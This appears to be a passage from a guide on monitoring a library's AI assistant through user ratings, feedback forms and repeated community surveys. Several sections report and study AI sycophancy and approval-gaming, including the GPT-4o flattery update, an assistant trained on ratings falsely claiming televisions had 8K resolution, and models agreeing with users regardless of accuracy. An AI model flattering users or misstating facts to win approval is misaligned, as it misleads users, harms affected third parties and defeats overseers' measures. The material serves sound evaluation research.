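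Some bias remains because patrons can still ignore the question. If a friendlier wording raises the satisfied patrons' response rate from 20% to 30%, the result climbs to 90%, again with no change in the outputs. That figure happens to be correct, because both groups now respond at the same rate, but the library has no way of knowing that. With the original wording, the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 97%, depending on how many of the 3,950 patrons who ignored the question were satisfied. Neither extreme is likely, but the library can narrow the range only by making assumptions about those patrons. It does know which conversations it asked about, so it can check whether the unanswered ones differ in topic, language or length.

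A question that appears only at the end of a conversation misses patrons who gave up halfway, so the library should choose conversations at the start and count those in which the patron left before seeing the question. A uniform sample also yields few answers about contested subjects. If patrons have 3,000 conversations a week on these subjects, a one-in-twenty draw picks 150 and brings in about 30 answers. Asking in half of them would bring in about 300. The library should report that group separately, since including it in an overall figure would require weighting some answers more than others.

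Recruited participants respond far more often. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI system for analysing genetic data in which participants had agreed to give feedback. They submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations (86.5%), and the true coverage may have been higher because one analysis could span several conversations. A few committed specialists can't represent a town, but the contrast shows that much of the non-response comes from the way an organisation asks for feedback.

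### Inferring dissatisfaction from behaviour

An organisation could avoid the response problem by inferring satisfaction from how people already behave. FINOS says that implicit feedback can be less biased. That is plausible for coverage, since every conversation leaves some trace, but the traces are hard to interpret.

Liu and colleagues use four categories of negative feedback from earlier work: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing. Positive feedback is scarcer, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found it in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. Users who have given up also end it, so the library can learn very little from the fact that someone left.

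Automated sentiment analysis uses a program, now usually a language model, to judge whether a message is positive, negative or neutral in tone. NIST suggests evaluating its use with the help of people experienced in user research (MG-4.1-003). Nam and colleagues did this at Google, treating the tone of each message as feedback on the previous reply. The program found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the number that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. To check its accuracy, two of the researchers labelled 50 turns from each category. Their final labels matched the program's for 75% of turns overall and 85% of negative turns. The program repeatedly mistook pasted error messages for user anger, so the researchers had a model separate the user's own words from the error text before judging sentiment.

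That average gives too little weight to the neutral labels, which the program assigned to about 75% of all turns. The researchers disagreed with a quarter of the neutral labels they checked. If the rest were wrong at the same rate, the program missed sentiment in roughly 19% of all turns, more than twice the 8% where it found any. This estimate rests on only 50 turns, but it's enough to make the 8% a doubtful measure of how many users were pleased or annoyed.

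Detecting the dissatisfaction that users themselves report is a harder test. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Detectors had to pick out the user messages that followed such a reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages. The researchers scored each detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over every setting from very cautious to very lax. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best detectors reached about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's message, and about 20% when it also saw the reply that the message followed. In one example, it mistook an ordinary change of topic for dissatisfaction.

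This is a small dataset, but the result makes sense. Google's researchers judged what users had expressed, while Saito and colleagues looked for what users felt. A person can be disappointed without typing anything that shows it, and even a better language model can't detect that from the text.

Even the rate of expressed feedback depends heavily on how it is defined. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (2026) used a model to classify follow-up messages in WildChat and found that about 82% were neutral and 17% negative. When Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, they found feedback in 30 of the second messages. Their sample was small, and they also counted requests for missing information as negative feedback, though a different reader might take many of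 those for ordinary follow-up questions. If the library changed its definition halfway through the year, its feedback rate could shift dramatically even if users behaved the same way.

Changing the detector has the same effect. On the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the flags from Liu and colleagues' automatic detector were correct (its precision), and it found 36% of the real cases of feedback (its recall). Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages in the library contain feedback. The detector would flag 118 messages at those rates, 72 of them correctly. If an upgrade raised recall to 50% at the same precision, the detector would flag 164 messages, so apparent feedback would rise by 39% with no change in the conversations.

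Implicit signs also measure the user's reaction, which may be unreasonable. *WildReward* includes a user who complained about a correct refusal, and Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. A patron who receives a pleasing but one-sided answer has no reason to show dissatisfaction. The library should therefore use sentiment analysis to find conversations worth reading, which is the main use Nam and colleagues propose, and should not report it as a measure of fit with community values.

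### A form that asks three different things

"Was this helpful?" leaves the patron to decide whose interests count. A landlord might ask the assistant for a letter telling a tenant to leave within a week. The letter does what he wanted, and other landlords might approve of it, but the tenant has a right to longer notice. A thumbs-up would record only the landlord's satisfaction. The library's form separates the judgements:

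| Question | Possible answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Did this reply help with what you came to do?" | Yes, partly, no | Useful to me |
| "Would most people who share your outlook on this subject find it acceptable?" | Yes, no, not sure | Acceptable to people like me |
| "Would other people affected by this reply find it acceptable?" | Yes, no, not sure, nobody else is affected | Acceptable to others affected |
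| "What, if anything, was wrong with it?" | Nothing, incorrect, incomplete, unclear, unsafe, one-sided, disrespectful, other (with room for a comment) | The reason |
| "Does the reply describe a group you belong to?" | Yes, no, rather not say | Who is judging |

The library should chart the first three answers separately. If usefulness stays at 88% for a year while acceptability to others falls from 81% to 70%, the assistant may have become more willing to take the asker's side. Averaging the two would hide much of that change.

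Answers to the third question are guesses. The landlord may not know what tenants think, and many patrons will answer "not sure". A rise in "no" answers is a reason to show the replies to the people concerned, whose own answers are the real evidence. People who never open the assistant will not see the form. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbot interfaces, argues for lasting social and institutional structures through which the people affected can raise their concerns, and a pop-up form can't provide these.

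Five questions are also too many for most patrons. The library could ask everyone in the random sample the first question and one of the other four, chosen at random, and still collect data for every series. Whatever format it chooses, it should keep the wording and order the same once the baseline period begins.

### What to keep with each rating

A rating without its circumstances can't help anyone find the cause of a change. The library stores these details with each one:

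| Stored detail | Change it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Model version, as the vendor reports it | The vendor has retrained or replaced the model |
| Version of the system prompt, filters and document collection | The library has altered the software around the model |
| Topic and language of the conversation | Patrons are asking different things, or different patrons are asking |
| How the question was shown: wording, position, and whether the patron volunteered or was drawn at random | The library has changed its way of asking |
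| Date and time | An update, a news story or a campaign coincided with the change |

The stored details can't show whether patrons have come to expect more, so detecting that takes a separate comparison. The library also needs the same details for conversations that nobody rated. Without them, it can't calculate response rates by topic or version, and would miss shifts like the one the new button produced.

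The text of the conversation is the most useful data to keep, but also the most dangerous. Patrons type in their debts, illnesses and immigration problems, and clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can preserve all of it. Sharma and colleagues analysed rated Claude conversations partly because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones, and the data included every turn before the rated message. Many users probably think they are only commenting on one answer.

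The library should say next to the button what a click will save, and let patrons send the rating without the conversation. It can delete the conversation text after a fixed period, say 90 days, and keep the rating with its version, topic and date. Answers to the last question on the form can reveal someone's religion, so the library should store them without a name or account number and avoid publishing results for very small groups. NIST advises organisations that collect feedback from users of a released product to follow standards for research with human subjects, including informed consent and compensation. Consent is also an issue when the library reads patrons' mood from their messages, since patrons who never pressed anything have not agreed to it.

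Letting people withhold their conversations makes the sample less accurate. Someone asking about bankruptcy is more likely to withhold the conversation than someone looking for a cookbook, so the texts that staff can read will over-represent harmless subjects. The library can measure this bias by comparing the topics of the saved and withheld conversations, but it shouldn't try to fix the bias by making consent harder to refuse.

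### Sorting the comments

Free-text comments can be compared over time only if staff sort them the same way every month. Two people first read a few hundred comments and draft categories, each with a definition and some examples. They then sort a new sample separately, compare the results, and rewrite the definitions they disagreed about. A comment can belong to more than one category. For example, Liu and colleagues found a user who praised an answer and, in the same message, asked the model to continue from step 17.

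Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders when a category is rare. Suppose each of them labels 15 of 100 comments "one-sided", and they agree on 10 of those and on 80 that are not. They agree 90% of the time. But two people who applied the label to 15% of comments at random would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.61$$

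Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Liu and colleagues' human coders reached 0.74 when they sorted messages into positive, negative and no feedback, but 0.60 when they also had to name the type of negative feedback. Agreement is lower for vaguer categories. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about a large study of ChatGPT conversations, reports agreement among human judges of 0.46 on a conversation's topic and only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. These figures are secondhand, but they fit the pattern and suggest asking coders "Does the patron say that the reply left out a point of view?" rather than "Is the patron unhappy with the quality?"

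A language model can then sort the rest, using the same written definitions. Every month, staff should code a random sample by hand, including comments the model left out of a category, because checking only the comments it included won't show which ones it missed. They should also keep using the same version of the model. When they have to replace it, they should first run both versions on last year's comments to see how much of any change comes from the new version.

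### When a group floods the channel

A low response rate makes a score easy to manipulate. Suppose a campaign group decides that the assistant is biased about a planned housing estate, and 300 of its members each open a conversation and press thumbs-down. The week's votes go from 720 up and 200 down to 720 up and 500 down, and approval falls from 78.3% to 59%. The score is meant to represent 100,000 conversations, but 300 people have lowered it by 19 points. A vendor or a proud project team could raise it just as easily.

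Such campaigns usually leave traces in the stored details. Ratings on one topic multiply within hours while other topics stay normal. Many of these ratings come from short conversations that begin with nearly the same question, with the vote cast too quickly for anyone to have read the reply, and the comments repeat whole phrases. A news story about the estate could also cause a sudden rise, but the questions and comments would be more varied.

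The random sample is much harder to flood because the library decides whom to ask. At one in twenty, only about 15 of the 300 campaigners would see the question. If the sample's result on housing stays level while the button score collapses, the library has good reason to think the drop came from a change in who was voting. Campaigners could open hundreds of conversations each, so the library should limit how often it asks the same visitor. It would need to recognise returning visitors, and a random code that expires after a week is less intrusive than a login.

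Coordinated complaints can still be accurate. A congregation might ask its members to report that the assistant misdescribes their faith, and they might all be right. The library should keep the votes, show the score with and without the coordinated burst, and have the disputed replies reviewed by raters who don't know which replies drew complaints.

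## When users approve of outputs that breach the standard

Ratings can mislead even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. A patron who enjoys a one-sided reply gives it an honest thumbs-up. If the assistant starts producing more such replies, approval can hold steady or rise while the outputs move away from the library's principles. A common form of this is sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

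### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a short account of the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The update included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

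Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. These outputs breached OpenAI's existing Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their votes, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they talked about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch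 process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the good test results against the testers' impressions, and it launched because the users' signals were positive.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had revealed the problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was fully in place for three or four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. User feedback had helped cause the fault and get it past review, and then it helped expose it. But this was a large change over a single weekend. If the same shift had arrived through a year of small updates, users would have had much less to notice.

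OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and didn't report how much of the shift came from the thumbs votes. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. Neither account includes a promise to stop training on thumbs votes.

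OpenAI has since measured how well its models comply with the Model Spec and asked about 1,000 people to rank replies, which partly fulfils its promises of better evaluation and broader feedback. Neither exercise shows whether a tester's doubts would now stop a launch. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small, later OpenAI model, two-answer questions in which the user stated their own view. The model agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the question set, whereas 50% would show no lean towards the user's view.

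### Approval in conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o case has no published numbers, but *Who's in Charge?* reports many. The rated Claude conversations described earlier are only part of that study, which covers more than flattery. It examines conversations that lead people to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated potential, meaning whether a conversation could have such an effect. For example, a reply that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort reality, whatever the user goes on to believe.

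The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. In checks against human labels, the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and the larger model came within one grade of the human rating more than 95% of the time. The second check is lenient, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one grade of every human rating except "severe". They warn against reading the rates as precise.

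Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, 76 of the library's 100,000 weekly conversations would be severe cases, though its patrons probably ask for different things. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

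Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed that they had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action at odds with their values, such as sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement in this sample. They think these figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chat to report a regret. But false alarms could make them too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, that alone would account for the whole 0.018%.

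The researchers studied approval in the separate collection of rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline for all rated conversations. This held for all three kinds of potential harm and was consistent across subjects. Among users who showed signs of actual harm, those who had adopted a false belief still approved more often than the baseline. Those who had acted against their values, or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, approved much less often, and many of them had expressed regret. Users can vote against harm they have noticed, but someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to vote against it.

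The flagged share also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, steeply around June, though it stayed below 10%. An increase in conversations about high-risk subjects can't fully explain this, because the flagged share rose within those subjects too. Since flagged conversations also earned above-average approval, Claude could have drifted in a way users liked, but people's reasons for rating may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 750 with a thumbs-up and 250 with a thumbs-down, and 40 of the 1,000 are flagged. If the model then makes fewer plain mistakes and 100 thumbs-down ratings of unflagged conversations disappear, approval rises from 75% to 83% and the flagged share from 4% to 4.4%, although the flagged conversations are the same.

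The researchers raise this possibility themselves, and add that people may have become more willing to disclose their troubles or that more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but built up gradually over several months. The researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

### Experiments on sycophantic answers

People who confide in an assistant may simply rate replies more generously than people debugging code, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply. Experiments can address this by randomly assigning people different replies.

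Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point (10%) less willing to make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels.

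Participants still rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality. In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the difference was about 9% for both an imagined quarrel and the live chat. The experiments measured people's intentions after a single exchange, so they don't show how many would actually have apologised.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, but its users reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social contacts, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. In another experiment, 500 people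 tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain tested whether users' approval keeps rising as a model becomes more sycophantic. They used system prompts to create "objective", mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with an ordinary version that had no such prompt. In a factual test where a simulated user kept pressing for another answer, the objective version ended with 82% of answers correct, the ordinary one with 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Their satisfaction averaged 4.41 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.76 for the objective one. It did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and either sycophantic one.

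This pattern is discouraging for anyone using satisfaction to detect drift. An assistant could go from ordinary to strongly sycophantic, and lose most of its accuracy under pressure, without the score visibly changing. A correction towards accuracy would lower the score and so look like a decline. However, the experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. The objective version may also have lost points for how it phrased disagreement rather than for disagreeing.

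*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives reasons to be less worried. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions drawn from a set of 30, on matters such as investing, charitable giving and forecasting. They said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings, narrowing the gap between opposing camps by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

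The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this benefit, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared the first replies of 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

The two sets of results can both be right, because Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared ordinary AI advice with no AI advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic reply with one that didn't take the user's side. An assistant can be better than no assistant and still worse than a franker one. Approval seems to rise from a frank assistant to an ordinary one, then level off or fall as the flattery becomes excessive. Ratings may therefore reveal a grovelling assistant but miss most of the drift that leads up to it.

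### Why approval and the standard come apart

A vote at the end of a conversation records how a reply feels to the user and what they expect to come of it. Every sentence in a reply can be true while something is missing, and the user may have no sign of the gap. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers. Among those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who talked to an unmodified chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. Similarly, an answer about a planning dispute can be one-sided even if all its facts are accurate.

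The user is also only one of the people affected. The person waiting for an apology in Cheng and colleagues' experiment doesn't get to rate the output, and neither does the tenant who receives the landlord's unlawful letter.

Training on votes makes both problems worse. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 replies have a fault, and 60 of those replies annoy the user while 40 please them. The votes are then a useful but incomplete warning. If the vendor trains the model to earn thumbs-up, the annoying faults might fall to 10 and the pleasing ones rise to 90, which would remove most of the complaints without reducing the number of faults. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

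In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as assistants in a simulated shop, using a larger model to play the customers and rate the service. When customers gave their ratings before learning what they had bought, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did.

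The researchers then tested two assistants with 200 real people. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. People's immediate ratings of the assistant trained on simulated outcomes correlated with how well their purchases served them. There was no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, so those ratings could no longer be used to detect poor outcomes.

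Developers can limit the damage by combining votes with other signals. *Who's in Charge?* includes a test of a preference model (a model that supplies a reward signal) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so it mostly avoided the bias of raw votes towards such replies without doing much to reduce them.

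### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct evidence supports delaying the rating. In the trial with 200 people, Liang and colleagues gave each participant a requirement for a product, let them question one of the two assistants, and asked them to rate the service once they had decided. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

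| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given the shop no reason to prefer either assistant. The library could similarly ask consenting patrons two weeks later whether an agency had accepted their form. But fewer people will answer, and an explanation of Hinduism has no later outcome to ask about. Asking later also doesn't help when people remain misled, as most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs did. It doesn't help the tenant either, since a landlord whose letter worked may approve of it even more after a month.

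People with no stake in the conversation can catch some of what the user misses. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and found that 11 AI models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. Those Reddit users had heard only one side, and Cheng and colleagues note that their verdicts probably reflect American norms. The wording of the question also matters. Participants in the imagined quarrels had no personal stake, but when the researchers asked them to take the user's place, they too preferred the sycophantic reply. The library should therefore ask outside raters whether a reply is fair to the other people involved, rather than whether they would have liked to receive it.

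The evidence for expert review is weaker. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that hadn't shown up in the numbers, but OpenAI didn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Reviewers would be more useful if they wrote down which replies would confirm their suspicion, so that someone could test it before launch. If an assistant seems too eager to agree, the library could submit each dispute twice, once as the landlord and once as the tenant, and count how often the assistant tells both they are right. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 pairs of personal conflicts. The objective version told both sides they were right in 19% of pairs, the ordinary one in 25% and the strongly sycophantic one in 63%. The test clearly separated two versions that had similar satisfaction scores.

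Asking about values separately from satisfaction also helps, provided the questions concern different things. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to rate several kinds of support from a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on validation, but not significantly higher on practical advice or new perspectives. A single question about helpfulness would have mixed these kinds of support together. Adding more questions about the user's feelings wouldn't help in the same way, because in Naveed and Fain's study, respect, trust and satisfaction were all higher for the ordinary version than for the more accurate one.

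Any of these measures could lose its value if the vendor trained on it, so the library has to reserve whole kinds of judgement for monitoring, not just individual records. If the vendor trains on half the thumbs votes and the library monitors the other half, the model still learns what earns a thumbs-up, and scores on both halves rise. The contract could let the vendor train on answers to "Did this reply help?" but reserve the fairness ratings and the landlord-and-tenant test for monitoring.

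Staff can make a measure unreliable even without training the model. If they try ten system prompts and keep the one with the best fairness score, they have optimised for that score, including its mistakes. They should choose the prompt with one set of cases and raters and check the result with another. The evidence for this separation is indirect, resting mainly on the correlation that disappeared in Liang and colleagues' shop. Separation also deprives the vendor of examples that could improve the model. The library can reduce that loss by reporting confirmed faults while keeping the scores and test cases private.

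### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

A patron might object that she is an adult, that she liked the reply, and that the library shouldn't mark it as a failure. The objection has some force. *Who's in Charge?* concedes that its approval figures could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and treats deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that don't fit a person's own values. It also warns that an AI system that replaces a user's values with its own, even with good intentions behind it, disempowers her in a different way. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra flattery less, so users judge well enough that an operator can't ignore them.

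A thumbs-up shows only part of what users want. Nearly half the respondents in the PRISM survey asked for truthfulness. The shoppers who used the misleading assistant lowered their average rating from 3.74 to 2.65 once they knew what they had bought. Acting on the later rating respects the judgement they made with better information.

The answer is different when the output affects other people. The landlord's approval of the letter doesn't establish that it is fair to the tenant. The library also owes other residents an accurate service, regardless of what one patron enjoys.

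Some patrons know that the assistant is flattering them, like it anyway, and are harming nobody else. The library should change as little as possible for them. It can offer a warmer tone as a setting, keep the same standard of accuracy under every setting, and record both the patron's satisfaction and the raters' judgement.

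## Surveying users and affected communities repeatedly

The library's form misses everyone who never opens the assistant, including many of the people its replies affect. The library has to survey these people directly and repeat the survey later to notice a change.

### The same people or new ones

An organisation can survey a panel, which is a recruited group of people it asks again at intervals, or draw a fresh sample each time. Suppose 1,000 residents judge a set of the assistant's replies each spring, and approval falls from 74% to 70%. Two fresh samples can show only the four-point fall. A panel can also show that 100 people went from approving to disapproving while 60 went the other way, and that most of the 100 are tenants.

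A panel also measures the change more precisely, because lasting differences between strict and lenient people cancel out. In this example, chance could shift the measured change by about 3.9 points either way with two fresh samples, nearly as much as the whole fall, but by only 2.5 points with the panel.

Panel members leave, however, and this can look like a change in opinion. Suppose nobody in the panel changes their mind, but over the year 10% of the 740 people who approve drop out, along with 30% of the 260 who don't. That leaves 666 people who approve and 182 who don't, so approval rises from 74% to 78.5%. The library can catch this by checking last year's answers from the remaining 848 people, 78.5% of whom already approved then. But it can't find out whether the people who left have changed their minds since.

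Panel members who are asked every spring whether a reply leaves out one side also learn to look for the missing side, so approval may fall because they have become sharper judges. The survey may even prompt some residents to start using the assistant, and then they no longer represent people who don't use it.

A rotating panel combines the two designs. Each round, 250 of the 1,000 people leave and 250 new ones join, so each person stays for four rounds. Suppose 66% of the returning members approve of the replies, compared with 76% of the newcomers. Both groups judge replies from the same pool, so the replies can't explain the gap, and it is too large to attribute to chance in groups of this size. The likely causes are practice and dropout, and the library should be wary of any trend that appears only among the returning members.

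Repeated surveys can also detect changes in residents' values, which AI may influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a population in which every person has an assistant that gradually learns their values and pulls them back towards what it has learned. When conditions changed, a strong pull could hold people to values that no longer suited them. The researchers built that pull into the model, so the simulation doesn't measure how strong it is in real life. Still, the library could record how often each respondent uses the assistant. If only heavy users' values shift, the assistant's influence is one possible reason, though heavy users differ from other residents in many ways.

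### A survey about outputs in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how to survey a broad public about AI outputs. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each participant judged outputs for a random 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, which gave roughly 1,000 judgements per prompt in each country.

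Participants chose among four replies to each prompt. One was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The researchers picked the other three so that two took opposite positions on some value and one balanced them. Most of the sets concerned two contrasts that earlier research had found in the World Values Survey: reason and social change versus religion and tradition, and personal autonomy versus economic and physical security.

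Preferences varied widely within every country, and these two contrasts explained little of the difference between countries. Zhang and colleagues also gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge where each reply stood. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all of the models' average scores fell in the secular, autonomy-minded corner, compared with only 41% of the human scores.

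People can choose only among the replies they see. When the researchers sampled four replies from the same model, the set included a traditional one 15% of the time on average, and one that favoured security 30% of the time. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised these shares to 60% and 53%. If the library surveyed residents using only its assistant's usual replies, residents could rank them but couldn't show that they wanted something else. The library should add a few alternatives written for the survey and keep those the same every year.

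The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. It used only sixty prompts, and participants judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. It also ran only once, so it offers a design for detecting drift but no evidence that drift occurred.

### Planning a round

The library first has to define its chosen community precisely, for example as residents aged 16 and over. It might post invitations to randomly chosen addresses, with a paper form and a phone number for people who aren't online. An online recruiter would be cheaper, but it would reach only people who have signed up to take studies online. The library could also recruit tenants and members of small congregations through their associations, but it should label those results separately, because organisers tend to invite people they know.

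Quotas set how many people to recruit from each group. If 1% of residents share a faith, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. The library could recruit 150 instead and count them as 1% of the town in the overall figure. But recruiters fill a quota with whoever in the group is easiest to reach, so those 150 people may not be typical of the group.

The library also has to sample replies. If all 1,000 residents judged the same eight replies, the library would learn very little about its 3,000 weekly conversations on contested questions. The same 8,000 judgments could cover 400 replies, with 20 residents judging each. The library should draw some of these replies at random from real conversations, with consent and with personal details removed, and produce the rest from prompts that stay the same each year. Staff should remove dates and version numbers so that nobody marks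 a reply down for being old. They should also mix in stored replies from earlier years, which the library will need later to tell whether the judges have changed. Each person should see the replies in a different order, because a mildly unfair reply looks better after a much worse one.

Translation can change both the question and the output. Zhang and colleagues used professional translators and dropped prompts that made no sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test. Half of the Indian participants read the material in Hindi and half in English. The models' answers also differed across languages, with some models giving more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. Polish-speaking residents should therefore judge what the assistant writes in Polish, as well as some translated replies so that their judgements can be compared with those of other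 residents. The library should also repeat its trial of the questions in each language.

How often the library should survey people depends on how often the vendor updates the model and how many participants the library can afford to recruit. Two large rounds a year may be more useful than twelve small ones if the library also stores outputs every week, so it can later examine the months between rounds. It should run the rounds in the same months every year, because school exams or a local election can change what people ask about and how they judge the answers.

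### Weighting the answers

Suppose people over 65 make up 30% of the town but only 10% of the respondents. Among respondents, 60% of the older group and 80% of everyone else approve of the replies. Unweighted approval is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80, or 78%. Weighting adjusts how much each answer counts so that each group's share of the survey matches its share of the town. Each older respondent counts three times (30/10), and each of the others counts about 0.78 times (70/90). Weighted approval is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80, or 74%.

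Weighting also prevents a false trend. If better recruitment next year raises older people's share of respondents to 20%, unweighted approval falls to 76% even though nobody's opinion has changed, while the weighted figure stays at 74%.

But weighting makes the result less precise, because a few people now carry much of the total. If $p_i$ is a group's share of the respondents and $q_i$ its share of the population, the usual estimate of the loss is the design effect:

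$$d=\sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}=\frac{0.3^2}{0.1}+\frac{0.7^2}{0.9}\approx 1.44$$

Dividing 1,000 respondents by 1.44 gives an effective sample size of about 690. The library would have done better to recruit 300 older people in the first place.

Most surveys weight answers by several characteristics. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, the panel company Dynata weighted by age, gender and education. It matched the sample to the population one characteristic at a time and repeated the cycle until all of them fit. This method gets the total for each characteristic right but not necessarily the combinations, so a weighted sample could have enough older people and enough tenants but almost no older tenants.

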